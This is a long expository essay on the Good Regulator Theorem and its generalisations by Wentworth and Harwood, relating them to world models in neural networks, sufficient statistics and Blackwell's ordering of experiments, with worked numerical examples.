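Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the result a "pretty neat theorem about random variables and entropy", but when a reader couldn't believe that this was the whole theorem, Harwood agreed that it had nothing to do with modelling and wasn't very interesting. Li and colleagues, by contrast, credit Conant and Ashby's idea of defining a model by an isomorphism as an important point of reference for their own definition, in which a world model is a kind of homomorphic image of whatever produces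 the network's data.

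## Regulators that see the system only in part

The 1970 proof doesn't cover a regulator that must rely on an observation X that leaves some of S uncertain. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits, where the regulator sees only the first five. If the hidden bits are independent fair coin tosses, each observation leaves 32 states equally likely.

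Wentworth and Harwood solve the problem in the same way. The regulator sees an observation X, which occurs with probability P(X). The state S depends on X, but with noise, so X determines only the posterior P(S|X). The regulator chooses R by a policy P(R|X). S and R then produce the outcome Z, possibly with further noise, according to a fixed rule P(Z|R,S).

In their diagrams the arrow runs from X to S, as if the regulator observed a cause of the state. For a gauge that measures the state imperfectly, the arrow would run from S to X. The proofs cover both cases because they use only the joint probabilities of X and S. They require that the regulator learns about S only through X, and that X affects Z only through S and R. If X is a siren that frightens the workers, and their fright affects the outcome, S must include their fright.

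### Maximising expected utility

Wentworth first solved this problem for expected utility, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. With a utility u(z) for each outcome, a policy's expected utility is

E[U] = Σ P(x) Σ P(r|x) Q(x,r), where Q(x,r) = Σ P(s|x) Σ P(z|r,s) u(z).

Q(x,r) is the expected utility of action r after observation x. As with full information, the regulator can maximise each term separately. Here there is one term for each observation.

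*Dealing with observations* (2026), a chapter of notes on stochastic optimisation, uses a card game to show how much work this saves. A dealer takes one card from a shuffled deck of four, numbered 1 to 4, and gives another to a gambler. The gambler looks at their own card and either folds, which earns nothing, or challenges, which wins a dollar if their card is higher than the dealer's and loses a dollar if it is lower. There are sixteen deterministic policies, but to find the best one the gambler needs only the expected winnings from a challenge with each card, which are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 dollars for cards 1 to 4. The best policy is therefore to challenge with a 3 or a 4 and fold otherwise, which earns a third of a dollar per game on average.

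In the formula for Q(x,r), x appears only inside P(s|x). If two observations have the same posterior, each action has the same expected utility after either one, so the same actions are best. An optimal regulator might still respond differently to the two observations if several actions tie for best, but Wentworth counts this as unnecessary complexity, as Conant and Ashby did with needless randomness. Without such variation, the regulator's behaviour is a function of the posterior, so it acts exactly like a regulator that calculates P(S|X) and decides from that alone.

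The simplicity condition matters only when actions tie for best. *Dealing with observations* proves that if every observation has a positive probability, an optimal policy must choose a best action after each one. So if every posterior has a single best action, every optimal regulator's action is a function of the posterior, however complex the regulator is.

Wentworth's result also follows from the principle of irrelevant information, a theorem David Blackwell published in 1964. It concerns a decision maker who sees two things, the second of which reveals nothing more about the state once the first is known. If the loss doesn't depend on the second either, the decision maker can ignore it and do just as well. In Wentworth's case, the first thing is the posterior and the second is X itself. Anyone who knows the posterior learns nothing further about S from X, so there is an optimal policy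 that uses the posterior alone.

Acting as a function of the posterior restricts a deterministic regulator only if at least two observations give the same posterior. In the card game every card gives a different posterior, since a gambler holding a 1 knows that the dealer has a 2, 3 or 4, a gambler holding a 2 knows that the dealer has a 1, 3 or 4, and so on. All sixteen deterministic policies are therefore functions of the posterior, and the result excludes none of them, not even the worst one, which challenges with a 1 or a 2 and folds otherwise.

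### Minimising the entropy of the outcome

When the goal is minimum entropy, the choices after different observations affect one another. This reminded Wentworth of embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Wentworth left this case open, and nearly four years later Harwood proved that the result holds for it too.

The proof relies on the concavity of entropy. Suppose someone tosses a coin, possibly a biased one, to decide whether to draw an outcome from distribution A or from distribution B. With q as the probability of A,

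H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B).

The left side is the entropy of the outcome for someone who didn't see the coin, and the right side is the average entropy for someone who did. The difference is the mutual information between the coin and the outcome. It is zero only if A and B are the same distribution or the coin always lands the same way.

Suppose that after some observation x of positive probability, the regulator plays r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise, where 0 < q < 1. Let A be the distribution of Z over all observations if the regulator always played r₁ after x, and B the distribution if it always played r₂, with its behaviour after every other observation unchanged. The regulator's actual distribution is qA + (1 − q)B. If A and B differ, the entropy of this mixture is greater than the weighted average qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B), so it is greater than at least one of H(A) and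 H(B). The regulator could therefore have done better by always playing one of the two actions after x, so it wasn't optimal.

An optimal regulator can therefore mix two actions only if A and B are the same. Since A and B differ only in what happens after x, r₁ and r₂ must then give the same distribution of outcomes after x. Mixing them is needless randomness, so an optimal regulator that avoids it plays a single action after each observation. The same argument works for three or more actions. It doesn't require finding the best policy for the other observations, because A and B already include whatever the regulator does after those.

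The dial from the first section, with a gauge that shows only whether S is 0, is a case where A and B have equal entropy. Suppose the regulator plays 0 when the gauge shows 0, and always plays 1 or always plays 2 when it shows "not 0". Under either policy, the dial stops at 0 with probability 2/3. Otherwise it stops at 2 if the regulator's policy is to play 1, and at 1 if its policy is to play 2. The entropy of the dial's final position is 0.918 bits under both policies, the lowest possible with this gauge. If the regulator chooses between the policies by tossing a fair coin, the dial stops at 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the entropy rises to 1.252 bits.

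It remains to show that the regulator acts alike after observations with equal posteriors. Harwood says only that a similar concavity argument works, but the details are short. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ have the same posterior, and that the regulator plays r₁ after x₁ and r₂ after x₂. Let A now be the overall distribution of Z if it played r₁ after both observations, and B the distribution if it played r₂ after both. Because the posteriors are equal, r₁ has the same distribution of outcomes after x₂ as after x₁, and likewise for r₂. The actual distribution is therefore wA + (1 − w)B, where

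w = P(x₁) / (P(x₁) + P(x₂)).

Because entropy is concave, one of the two uniform policies gives a lower entropy unless A and B are the same, in which case the different responses serve no purpose. A regulator that responds differently to x₁ and x₂ is in effect choosing its response at random, using the observation as the source of randomness. If the dial's gauge showed "not 0" in red or green at random, with equal probability, then playing 1 on red and 2 on green would also give 1.252 bits.

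### What the new proof no longer assumes

Harwood's version drops the 1970 proof's assumptions that the regulator sees S and that S and R determine the outcome. Harwood's post originally listed the second assumption as a requirement, but Harwood later withdrew it as unnecessary. Harwood's proof also allows more than one distribution of outcomes to have the minimum entropy. In this version, an optimal regulator brings about a single distribution of outcomes after each observation, rather than a single outcome in each state as in the 1970 lemma.

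A commenter on Harwood's post objected that the theorem ignored unmodelled influences on Z, which real systems always have. Harwood replied that the new version covers variables that affect the outcome but are hidden from the regulator. The new version therefore also suits Wentworth's method of using coin tosses to convert utility into entropy, which needs coins the regulator can't see.

The regulator still has to be exactly optimal for fixed probabilities, and it acts only once. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example of why the last restriction matters. An agent has to get from the first of three states to the third, which takes one action in the first state and a different one in the second. The first two states look identical, so an agent that has no memory and never randomises takes the same action in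 both and never arrives. An agent that chooses at random at every step is certain to get there eventually.

The concavity argument doesn't apply to this agent because it uses the same rule more than once. If it plays a with probability q, it plays a and then b with probability q(1 − q). That probability is a quarter for a fair coin but zero for "always a" and for "always b", so it isn't an average of what those two rules achieve. An agent that remembered its last action wouldn't need to randomise. Randomising can help even in a single decision if the policy has to satisfy a constraint, as *Dealing with observations* notes. One example would be a cap on the average number of repairs.

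### Three alarms and one repair

Suppose a machine is either faulty or sound, and a regulator decides whether to repair it. The utility is 1 if the regulator repairs a faulty machine or leaves a sound one alone, and 0 otherwise. The regulator can't inspect the machine, but it receives one of four equally likely signals.

| Signal | Chance of a fault | Expected utility of repairing | Expected utility of leaving it | Best action |
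|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Repair |
| Red lamp | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Repair |
| Buzzer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Repair |
| No alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Leave |

Repair is the better choice whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.5, because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. *Dealing with observations* gives the general rule in an exercise about a sensor that monitors a river for a factory accident. If a false alarm has a loss of C₀ and a missed accident has a loss of C₁, raising the alarm is the better choice when the chance of an accident is above C₀/(C₀ + C₁). If a missed accident is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1.

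The bell and the lamp give the same posterior, so under both theorems a regulator without needless variation must respond to them in the same way. The buzzer gives a different posterior but leads to the same action. Someone who sees the regulator start a repair can tell that the chance of a fault is above 0.5, but not whether it is 0.6 or 0.9. The signal has an entropy of 2 bits, the posterior 1.5 bits and the action 0.811 bits.

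Minimising entropy also leads to one response for all three alarms. If the outcome is whether the regulator decided correctly, the policy in the table is correct 82.5% of the time and has an outcome entropy of 0.669 bits. The reverse policy, which repairs the machine only when there is no alarm, is wrong 82.5% of the time and has the same entropy. Repairing the machine after the bell and the buzzer but not after the lamp would raise the entropy to 0.954 bits.

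The best regulator here isn't a model of the machine in the mapping sense. Four per cent of faulty machines give no alarm, and the regulator leaves those alone while it repairs the rest. The same state therefore leads to different actions, so R isn't a function of S, even though the regulator never randomises. With noisy observations, Conant and Ashby's conclusion holds only in the weaker form that R is a function of the posterior.

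That statement doesn't require the regulator to calculate the posterior. One regulator might store the machine's failure rate and the reliability of each alarm, use Bayes' rule to find the chance of a fault, and compare it with 0.5. Another might be a relay that starts a repair whenever any of the three alarms sounds. The relay stores no probabilities and can't tell the alarms apart, but it follows the same policy. As Harwood points out, the word "posterior" suggests a belief that someone updates, while the theorem needs only a conditional distribution. Here, that distribution includes the nine-in-ten chance of a fault when the bell rings, which holds whether or not anyone has calculated it.

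Both results are therefore behavioural, like the 1970 theorem, and the relay satisfies them as well as the calculating regulator does. If repairs became so expensive that they were worthwhile only above 0.7, the calculating regulator could immediately stop responding to the buzzer, whereas someone would have to rewire the relay. But both results assume a fixed task, so the two regulators count as equally good.

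## When the task is revealed after the observation

The relay and the calculating regulator do equally well only as long as the price of a repair stays the same. Suppose the alarm sounds at night and the regulator receives the price in the morning, when the alarm is silent. At the old price, a repair is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 0.5, and at a higher price only if it is above 0.7. A relay that stored only "an alarm sounded" will sometimes choose wrongly at the higher price. To choose correctly at both prices, a regulator must have stored whether the alarm was the buzzer, but it need not distinguish the bell from the lamp.

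The last theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* concerns this kind of delay. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood notes that people call it the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, a name Wentworth later adopted. Unlike the one-stage theorems, it has a conclusion about something inside the regulator, its memory.

### Two stages and three tasks

The regulator first receives X and stores M, which can be anything from a full copy of X to nothing. It then loses access to X. A later input, Y, sets the task, and the regulator chooses R using only M and Y. The outcome Z depends on S, R and Y.

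For example, let S be two independent fair bits. X consists of an exact copy of the first bit, a noisy reading of the second, a flag and a colour. The reading is wrong either 10% or 30% of the time, with both rates equally likely, and the flag shows which rate applies. The colour is red or blue at random, independently of everything else.

Y determines which of three tasks the regulator faces. In the first, the regulator guesses the first bit and earns 1 if correct. In the second, it guesses the second bit for the same reward. In the third, it can either guess the second bit for that reward or take a guaranteed 0.8.

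| Reading of second bit | Error rate | P(second bit is 1) | Best guess | Best choice with 0.8 on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 1 | Guess 1 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.7 | 1 | Take 0.8 |
| 0 | 30% | 0.3 | 0 | Take 0.8 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.1 | 0 | Guess 0 |

Each of these four cases can occur with either value of the first bit, so there are eight equally likely posteriors, with an entropy of 3 bits. How much of this the regulator has to store depends on the tasks it may face.

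| Tasks that Y may set | What M has to keep | H(M) in bits | I(M;S) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the first bit | First bit | 1 | 1 |
| Guess either bit | First bit, reading | 2 | 1.278 |
| All three tasks | First bit, reading, flag | 3 | 1.325 |

No task requires the colour. A regulator that stored it anyway would use 4 bits and still have 1.325 bits of information about S.

The flag takes up one bit of memory but adds only 0.047 bits of information about S. It is worth storing because it indicates how reliable the reading is, and the best action in the third task depends on that reliability.

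The plain guess at the second bit matters too. If Y could set only the first and third tasks, the regulator could discard the reading whenever the error rate was 30%, because it would take the 0.8 regardless. M would then have six possible contents and an entropy of 2.5 bits.

### The proof

A strategy, for a given observation x, is the complete list of what the regulator would do under each task. The expected utility is

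E[U] = Σ P(x) Σ P(y) Σ P(r|x,y) Q(x,y,r), where Q(x,y,r) = Σ P(s|x) Σ P(z|r,s,y) u(z).

As in the one-stage problem, the regulator can choose the best strategy for each observation separately. Wentworth assumes that the optimal policy is unique, so if every observation and every task has positive probability, each combination of x and y has a single best action.

As before, x enters Q(x,y,r) only through P(s|x), so two observations with the same posterior have the same best action under every task, and therefore the same best strategy. Changing the colour from red to blue changes none of the numbers in the first table, so the best strategy stays the same.

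The converse needs a condition on the tasks. Wentworth calls a set of tasks rich enough if, for any two observations with different posteriors, the best action in at least one task differs between them. The two guessing tasks are not rich enough, because probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 lead to the same guesses. Adding the third task makes the set rich enough, so unequal posteriors always give unequal strategies.

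Now consider the memory. The regulator acts on M and Y alone, so if two observations can leave the same content in memory, the regulator must act alike after both. An optimal regulator can do this only if the two have the same best strategy, and with rich enough tasks they then have the same posterior. M therefore determines the posterior. Writing T for the posterior, this gives

H(M) = H(T) + H(M|T).

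The problem fixes the first term. The second is the information the memory holds beyond the posterior, such as the colour, and it is zero exactly when M is a function of T. A regulator can bring it to zero without losing any utility, because the same strategies are optimal whenever the posteriors are equal. In the smallest sufficient memory, M and T therefore determine each other, so M is the posterior up to relabelling.

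Wentworth's summary has four conditions: the regulator maximises expected utility exactly, the information arrives in stages and the regulator has to keep it, keeping it uses scarce resources, and the later input can set a rich enough range of tasks. As in the one-stage version, X can affect the outcome only through S and the regulator's action. If a task rewarded naming the colour, the colour would therefore have to be part of S.

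The formula treats Y as independent of the system, but the proof does not require this. Y might set the task and also provide a second noisy reading of S. As long as the noise in that reading is unrelated to X, the regulator's new posterior is proportional to P(s|x)P(y|s), so the regulator still needs only the old posterior from X.

### How much the theorem adds

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a post by a graduate student, argues that results of this kind are corollaries of the minimal map theorem. That theorem concerns the smallest summary of data that keeps all the information relevant to a question. For a yes-or-no question, this summary is the probability of "yes" given the data, and any other summary that keeps all the relevant information is enough to compute this probability. In a comment, Wentworth fully accepted this view of the 1970 theorem and said that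 he does "at least somewhat endorse it" for his own version too.

The objection is fair when applied to the last step of the proof, which Wentworth also links to the minimal map theorem. The two-stage theorem adds a reason for the regulator to keep everything relevant to S, based on the richness condition. But that condition is nearly the same as the conclusion, since it requires different posteriors to call for different behaviour.

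It would be an empty condition if no natural set of tasks met it, but simple bets do. Two different posteriors must disagree about the probability of at least one state. A task that offers 1 for correctly naming that state, or a sure amount between the two probabilities, then has different best actions. A finite collection of such bets can separate any finite number of posteriors. (The next section takes up the general question of which summaries are good enough for every decision, which David Blackwell answered.)

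The same post argues that a regulator with one fixed objective needs to model only its utility, and that this is consistent with "model-free" reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how valuable its actions are without learning to predict their consequences. Such a regulator needn't model the whole system, as the post says, but it can also do without the model of utility that the post calls the minimum. For example, someone who only has to guess the second bit can forget the flag, even though the flag changes the expected reward from 0.9 to 0.7. Storing the best guess takes 1 bit, while storing the expected reward of each guess takes 2.

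### Weakening the conditions

If there are only a few possible tasks, the regulator may not need to remember everything it learns about S. A reader summarizing Wentworth's post first described the richness condition as requiring every aspect of S to be important for performance. Wentworth replied that importance isn't enough, because something can affect the outcome without affecting the best strategy. For the same reason, the sure payment in the third task has to lie between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.6 the regulator should always guess, and at 0.95 it should always take the money, so either way it doesn't need to remember the flag. If the flag could show any error rate between 0 and 50%, there would be infinitely many posteriors, and no finite set of tasks with finitely many actions could separate them all.

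When actions can tie for best, the conclusion needs a stronger richness condition. To force the regulator to tell two posteriors apart, some task must have no best action in common between them. Wentworth says that the conclusion holds without a unique optimum, although the proof must then track sets of optimal strategies. Suppose the sure payment is exactly 0.9. Guessing and taking the money are equally good when the error rate is 10%, and taking the money is better when it is 30%. The sets of best actions differ but overlap, so a regulator that always takes the money is optimal without storing the flag.

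Without a limit on memory, an optimal M must still determine the posterior, but it no longer has to discard everything else. A regulator could store a complete copy of X, including the colour, and begin computing only once it knows the task. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth calls the theorem's memory limit "somewhat-artificial" because the theorem imposes it directly and leaves out any process, such as evolution or training, that would select one regulator over another.

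The theorem's conclusion depends most on its requirement of exact optimality. If the three tasks are equally likely, a regulator with all 3 bits scores 0.883 on average, and one that drops the flag scores 0.867. If the third task comes up once in a thousand times, dropping the flag lowers the average score by 0.00005. An exactly optimal regulator must store the flag in either case, but a designer who could tolerate a loss of 0.02 could drop it and use a third less memory.

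Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, which studies agents that must act nearly optimally in several environments without being told which one they are in. If the same action is nearly optimal in two environments, the agent may not need to remember which of them it is in. Their theorem therefore covers pairs of environments whose good actions don't overlap and are better than the rest by a fixed margin. A later section discusses the bounds that *What Capable Agents Must Know* derives for imperfect agents.

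### Applying the theorem to neural networks

Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, sketched how the result might apply to a large neural network during training. He treated the untrained network as a collection of subnetworks, or "lottery tickets", some of which already make fairly good decisions. Training gives those subnetworks more and more influence. When information arrives in stages, the best of them will contain a component that compresses X and stores it until Y arrives.

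Kokotajlo doubted that real training data would be varied enough to fully satisfy the richness condition, but expected the component to store all and only the information that had mattered to performance so far. Kokotajlo concluded that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. In a later review, Kokotajlo admitted not knowing enough mathematics to judge the proof, but found it remarkable that such conclusions might be "provable-given-plausible-conditions" and hoped that someone would turn the post into a paper.

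Wentworth called the sketch basically correct. Applying the theorem to a particular network would take some care, because the choice of what to count as the system, the memory, the two inputs and the outcome depends on the network's design. Wentworth expected this to be possible for most designs used in practice.

This setup can be applied to a neural network in at least two ways. The reader who was preparing the summary took X to be the training data, M the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the later input a new image to classify. Wentworth agreed about the training data and suggested that S should be whatever the network has to predict. On this reading there is a real delay, because the network no longer has its training data when it receives the new image. It is less clear that the network is penalized for using memory. Ordinary training rewards correct answers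 and doesn't directly penalize information in the weights, so the network may well keep the equivalent of the colour. Kokotajlo's "all" therefore depends on near-perfect performance, and "only" depends on a memory penalty that training may not impose.

X could also be the beginning of a text, M the network's internal state after reading it, and Y a question at the end. But a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, still has access to the earlier text when it reaches the question, so it doesn't have to compute a posterior in advance.

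Some trained networks do contain posteriors. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by a process with hidden states. An ideal predictor would keep a posterior over the hidden states and update it with each symbol. Shai and colleagues found that a linear function could recover these posteriors from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to.

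This fits Kokotajlo's prediction, but its value as evidence for the theorem is limited, partly because a linear function can recover a great deal from an untrained network. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applied the same kind of test to transformers trained on sequences from interacting agents. The recovered posteriors accounted for at least 83% of the variance in the true ones before any training, and at least 99.8% after 50,000 training steps. Overwriting a posterior inside the network provides better evidence. *Beliefs in feedback* did this and found that the trained networks do use their posteriors.

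A network may also need the posterior for its immediate task. In the synthetic data that Shai and other colleagues used in a later study, the posterior for each hidden part of the process corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of that part's next output. A network that predicts the next token well has to represent those probabilities whether or not another task arrives later.

### A stored posterior and a model of the parts

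Wentworth had no plans to write the paper that Kokotajlo wanted, because the theorem was only a side project in the search for conditions under which a regulator's model matches the structure of its environment, as well as having the right input-output behavior.

*15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, gives an example of what this would involve. The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by tracking whether the concentration is rising as it swims, through chemical changes to receptor molecules on its surface. Biologists say that the cell keeps an internal model of its surroundings, but their equations describe only the chemistry. Wentworth wanted a method that would start from the chemistry and recover "something that is semantically its world model".

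*Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), also by Wentworth, describes the conclusion of the two-stage theorem as an "explicit Bayesian world model" inside the system, but acknowledges that the theorem assumes the system's division into parts. To apply the theorem, someone must already know which component is M. The theorem then justifies calling M the model, and determines its content only up to relabelling.

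Relabelling can hide a great deal. Suppose that two regulators for the two-bit example each have a memory of three switches. The first uses one switch for the first bit, one for the reading and one for the flag (on if the error rate is 10%). The second sets its switches as follows:

- Switch 1 is on if the first bit and the reading differ.
- Switch 2 is on if the first bit and the flag differ.
- Switch 3 is on if an odd number of the three are 1, counting the flag as 1 when it is on.

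The second regulator can recover the first bit, the reading and the flag from its switches. The first bit is 1 if an odd number of switches are on, the reading is 1 if switches 2 and 3 differ, and the flag is on if switches 1 and 3 differ. Both memories have an entropy of 3 bits and both regulators are optimal, so the theorem does not distinguish between them. But in the second memory, no single switch carries any information about either bit of S. No linear function of the switches predicts either bit better than a constant guess, so a researcher who used linear functions to look for a world model, as Li and colleagues propose, would find one in the first regulator and none in the second. Flipping switch 1 in the second memory changes the values that the regulator recovers for both the first bit and the error rate.

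Neither memory contains the number 0.9. The regulator's fixed rule for turning M and Y into an action reflects the sensor's reliability, but the regulator needn't represent that reliability. If the lower error rate rose from 10% to 25% and the flag still worked, the same switch settings would correspond to a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.9. The regulator should then take the guaranteed 0.8, but it would keep guessing until someone changed its rule.

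Even so, both memories do more than the bicycle spring in Thobani's counterexample. Each setting of the switches corresponds to a prediction about the second bit, and the regulator relies on that prediction when the task is revealed. But the second memory lacks a separate component for each part of the system.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) investigate whether trained networks have such components. They compare two ways of storing a posterior about a system with several parts. A joint code keeps a probability for every combination of states, and a factored code keeps a separate distribution for each part. For two bits, the joint code needs three independent numbers and the factored code needs two. For five parts with three dimensions each, as in their experiments, the joint code needs 242 and the factored code needs 10.

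The factored code loses no information if the parts are independent given the observation, as in the two-bit example. But it can lose all the information in other cases, such as when X shows only whether the two bits are equal. Each bit on its own would then still have a probability of one half of being 1, so the factored code would have nothing to store.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of all five parts, with nothing in the data to indicate that there were five. When the parts were independent, the networks' activity settled into about 10 dimensions, with a separate subspace for each part. The result was much the same in larger networks with 480 dimensions, which is enough for the joint code.

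The two-stage theorem can't explain this preference because it measures memory in bits of entropy, and two codes that store the posterior without loss have the same entropy, however many dimensions they use. The networks also learned the factored code first when the parts were not independent, even though this made their predictions less accurate. They only gradually added the dimensions needed to represent how the parts were related.

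## Which information decisions need: sufficient statistics and Blackwell's ordering

In Wentworth's two-stage theorem, the regulator's tasks are varied enough that it has to store the posterior. Statisticians around 1950 had already asked how much of an observation a decision-maker needs in general, and when one source of information is better than another for every decision-maker.

### Enough for every decision, or for one

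A summary T of the observation X is a sufficient statistic for S if someone who knows T can learn nothing more about S from X:

P(S|X) = P(S|T).

A weaker notion of sufficiency applies to a single decision problem, meaning one set of actions and one utility function. T is sufficient for that problem if the best policy based on T achieves the same expected utility as the best policy based on X. In the three-alarm machine example, a note that records only "alarm" or "no alarm" is sufficient for deciding on a repair when the two possible mistakes are equally bad. It isn't sufficient for S, because it merges the bell and the buzzer, which give different posteriors.

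A sufficient statistic for S is enough for every decision problem about S, because the expected utility of an action depends on X only through the posterior, which is itself a sufficient statistic. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved a version of this that doesn't depend on a prior. He replaced each observation x with the list of probabilities P(x|s), one for each state s, rescaled to add up to 1. This list is the posterior under a uniform prior, and anyone with a different prior can calculate their own posterior from it. Blackwell showed that for every set of actions, a decision-maker who sees only the list can achieve the same expected loss in each state as one who sees x.

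A regulator that treats two different posteriors as the same does worse than it could on at least one of the simple bets described in the previous section. Any summary that allows the best decision in every problem must therefore determine the posterior.

A single problem usually needs less, and may have no use for an observation that is plainly informative. In an exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), there are two equally likely states and a meter that shows the true one three times in four. A regulator that earns 1 for naming the state succeeds 75% of the time with one reading. Two independent readings agree with probability 5/8, and are then right nine times in ten. When they disagree, the states are equally likely again. The success rate with two readings is therefore

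5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The second reading raises the information about S from 0.189 to 0.332 bits but doesn't improve the decision, because the regulator never does better by overruling the first reading. The second reading becomes useful if the regulator can also choose a guaranteed payoff of 0.8. With only one reading, it should always take the guaranteed payoff, but with two it can raise its average payoff to 0.8625 by naming the state when the readings agree and taking the 0.8 when they disagree.

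### Blackwell's theorem

An observation channel is a table of the probabilities P(x|s) of each reading in each state. Channel X′ is a garbling of channel X if one can produce it by adding noise to X. This means that there is a rule g(x′|x), the same in every state, such that

P(x′|s) = Σ g(x′|x) P(x|s),

where the sum runs over the readings x. Forgetting the second of two meter readings is a simple garbling.

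Blackwell's theorem states that X′ is a garbling of X exactly when every decision-maker does at least as well with X as with X′, whatever their utility function and prior. Blackwell proved in 1951 that a garbling is never better than the original, but proved the converse only for two states. Blackwell (1953) reports in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that Sherman and Stein then proved the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gives a new proof without this restriction. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) calls the result the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem.

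The easy direction is a simulation argument. Suppose X′ is a garbling of X, and that someone with X′ follows a policy π(r|x′). Someone with X can draw a simulated reading x′ from g(x′|x) and then follow the same policy. In state s, this person takes action r with probability

Σ P(x|s) Σ g(x′|x) π(r|x′) = Σ P(x′|s) π(r|x′),

which is the same as for the person with X′. The two therefore have the same expected utility in every state, and the best policy for X can only be better.

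For the other direction, suppose X′ is not a garbling of X, and let the available actions be the possible readings of X′. Someone with X′ can report the reading, so their actions follow the table P(x′|s). Nobody with X can produce this table, because doing so would make X′ a garbling of X.

The tables that someone with X can produce form a convex set, since tossing a coin to choose between two policies gives a mixture of their tables. The set is also closed, so a flat surface separates it from P(x′|s), which lies outside it. This surface gives a number v(r,s) for each action r and state s. If we multiply each entry of a table by its number and add up the results, the total is higher for P(x′|s) than for any table in the set. If v is the utility function and all states are equally likely, the expected utility is this total divided by the number of states, so X′ is strictly better than X in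 this problem.

A garbling may still be useful alongside the original. Suppose that a room's deviation from its usual temperature has a variance of 1, and that two thermometers have errors with variances of 1 and 2, all normally distributed. The noisier thermometer is a garbling of the better one. Reading the better one alone reduces the variance of the deviation to 0.5, and reading both reduces it to 0.4 if their errors are independent. The noisier one adds nothing only if its reading is the better one's reading plus further noise.

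A regulator makes its memory M from the full observation X, so M is literally a garbling of X. No memory can therefore outperform X on any task.

### Two alarms that nobody can rank

Blackwell's order is partial, because in many pairs of channels neither is a garbling of the other. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a pair in which each channel reports one state without error and the other with noise. Two alarms for a machine that is equally likely to be faulty or sound can form a similar pair. The sensitive alarm rings for every faulty machine, but also for 10% of sound ones. The quiet alarm never rings for a sound machine, but misses 5% of faulty ones.

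Noise can't turn either alarm into the other. The quiet alarm is sometimes silent when the machine is faulty, so a rule that used it to catch every fault would have to ring after both a ring and silence, and would then ring for every machine. The sensitive alarm may either ring or stay silent when the machine is sound, so a rule that used it and never rang for a sound machine could never ring at all.

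| Alarm | I(X;S) in bits | Expected loss if each mistake costs 1 | Expected loss if a missed fault costs 10 and a needless repair costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0.758 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Quiet | 0.855 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

The quiet alarm provides more information about the machine and is better when missed faults and false alarms are equally bad. When missed faults are much worse, its expected loss is five times that of the sensitive alarm.

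QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent criterion, under which X is at least as informative as X′ if it reduces expected uncertainty at least as much by every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy is one such measure, and mutual information is the expected reduction in it. Each decision problem gives another, which is the lowest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve with a given posterior. If X′ is a garbling of X, X is at least as good by all these measures. Different measures rank the two alarms differently, so entropy can't settle which is better.

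Rauh and colleagues also show that one channel can carry at least as much mutual information as another for every distribution of states and still be worse for some decision. In their example, the state S is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. One action has utility 1 in state 1, the other has utility 1 in state 2, and both have utility 0 otherwise. A detailed sensor always shows "low" in state 0 and "high" in state 2. In state 1 it shows "low" a third of the time and "high" otherwise. A coarse sensor can't distinguish states 0 and 1. It shows "low" two thirds of the time in both and "high" otherwise, and always shows "high" in state 2. The detailed sensor gives 0.656 bits about S and the coarse one 0.311, but the best expected utility is 3/8 with the detailed sensor and 1/2 with the coarse one. Much of the detailed sensor's extra information helps identify state 0, where the choice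 of action makes no difference.

### The least information a policy can use

One can also start from the decision and ask how little information about the state it requires. Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006), in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, define relevant information as the smallest mutual information between state and action among the policies that maximise expected utility:

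min I(S;R), over policies P(R|S) with E[U] = U_max.

The minimum is 0 bits for the radio and 1.585 bits for the dial when the goal is to stop it at 0. Relevant information therefore differs between two problems that the mapping sense of "model" does not distinguish.

Taking the minimum matters when several actions are equally good. Suppose there are two equally likely states. The first requires action a, while a and b are equally good in the second. A regulator that tosses a coin in the second state has 0.311 bits of mutual information between its action and the state. A regulator that always plays a does just as well with zero bits. An earlier definition by Polani and other colleagues assumed the coin toss, so it overstated the information the problem requires.

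Polani and colleagues contrast this amount of information with its value. Suppose a quiz contestant chooses between two doors, with 100,000 behind one and 99,999 behind the other. Always picking the better door takes 1 bit, but that bit is worth only half a unit on average. A contestant willing to give up that half unit needs no information. Polani and colleagues therefore also replace U_max with a lower target and find the least information needed to reach it. The results for all targets form a trade-off curve.

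### Four equally likely states

Let S be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so its entropy is 2 bits. A perfect policy uses 1 bit if the regulator only has to report whether S is odd or even, and 2 bits if it has to report the value of S.

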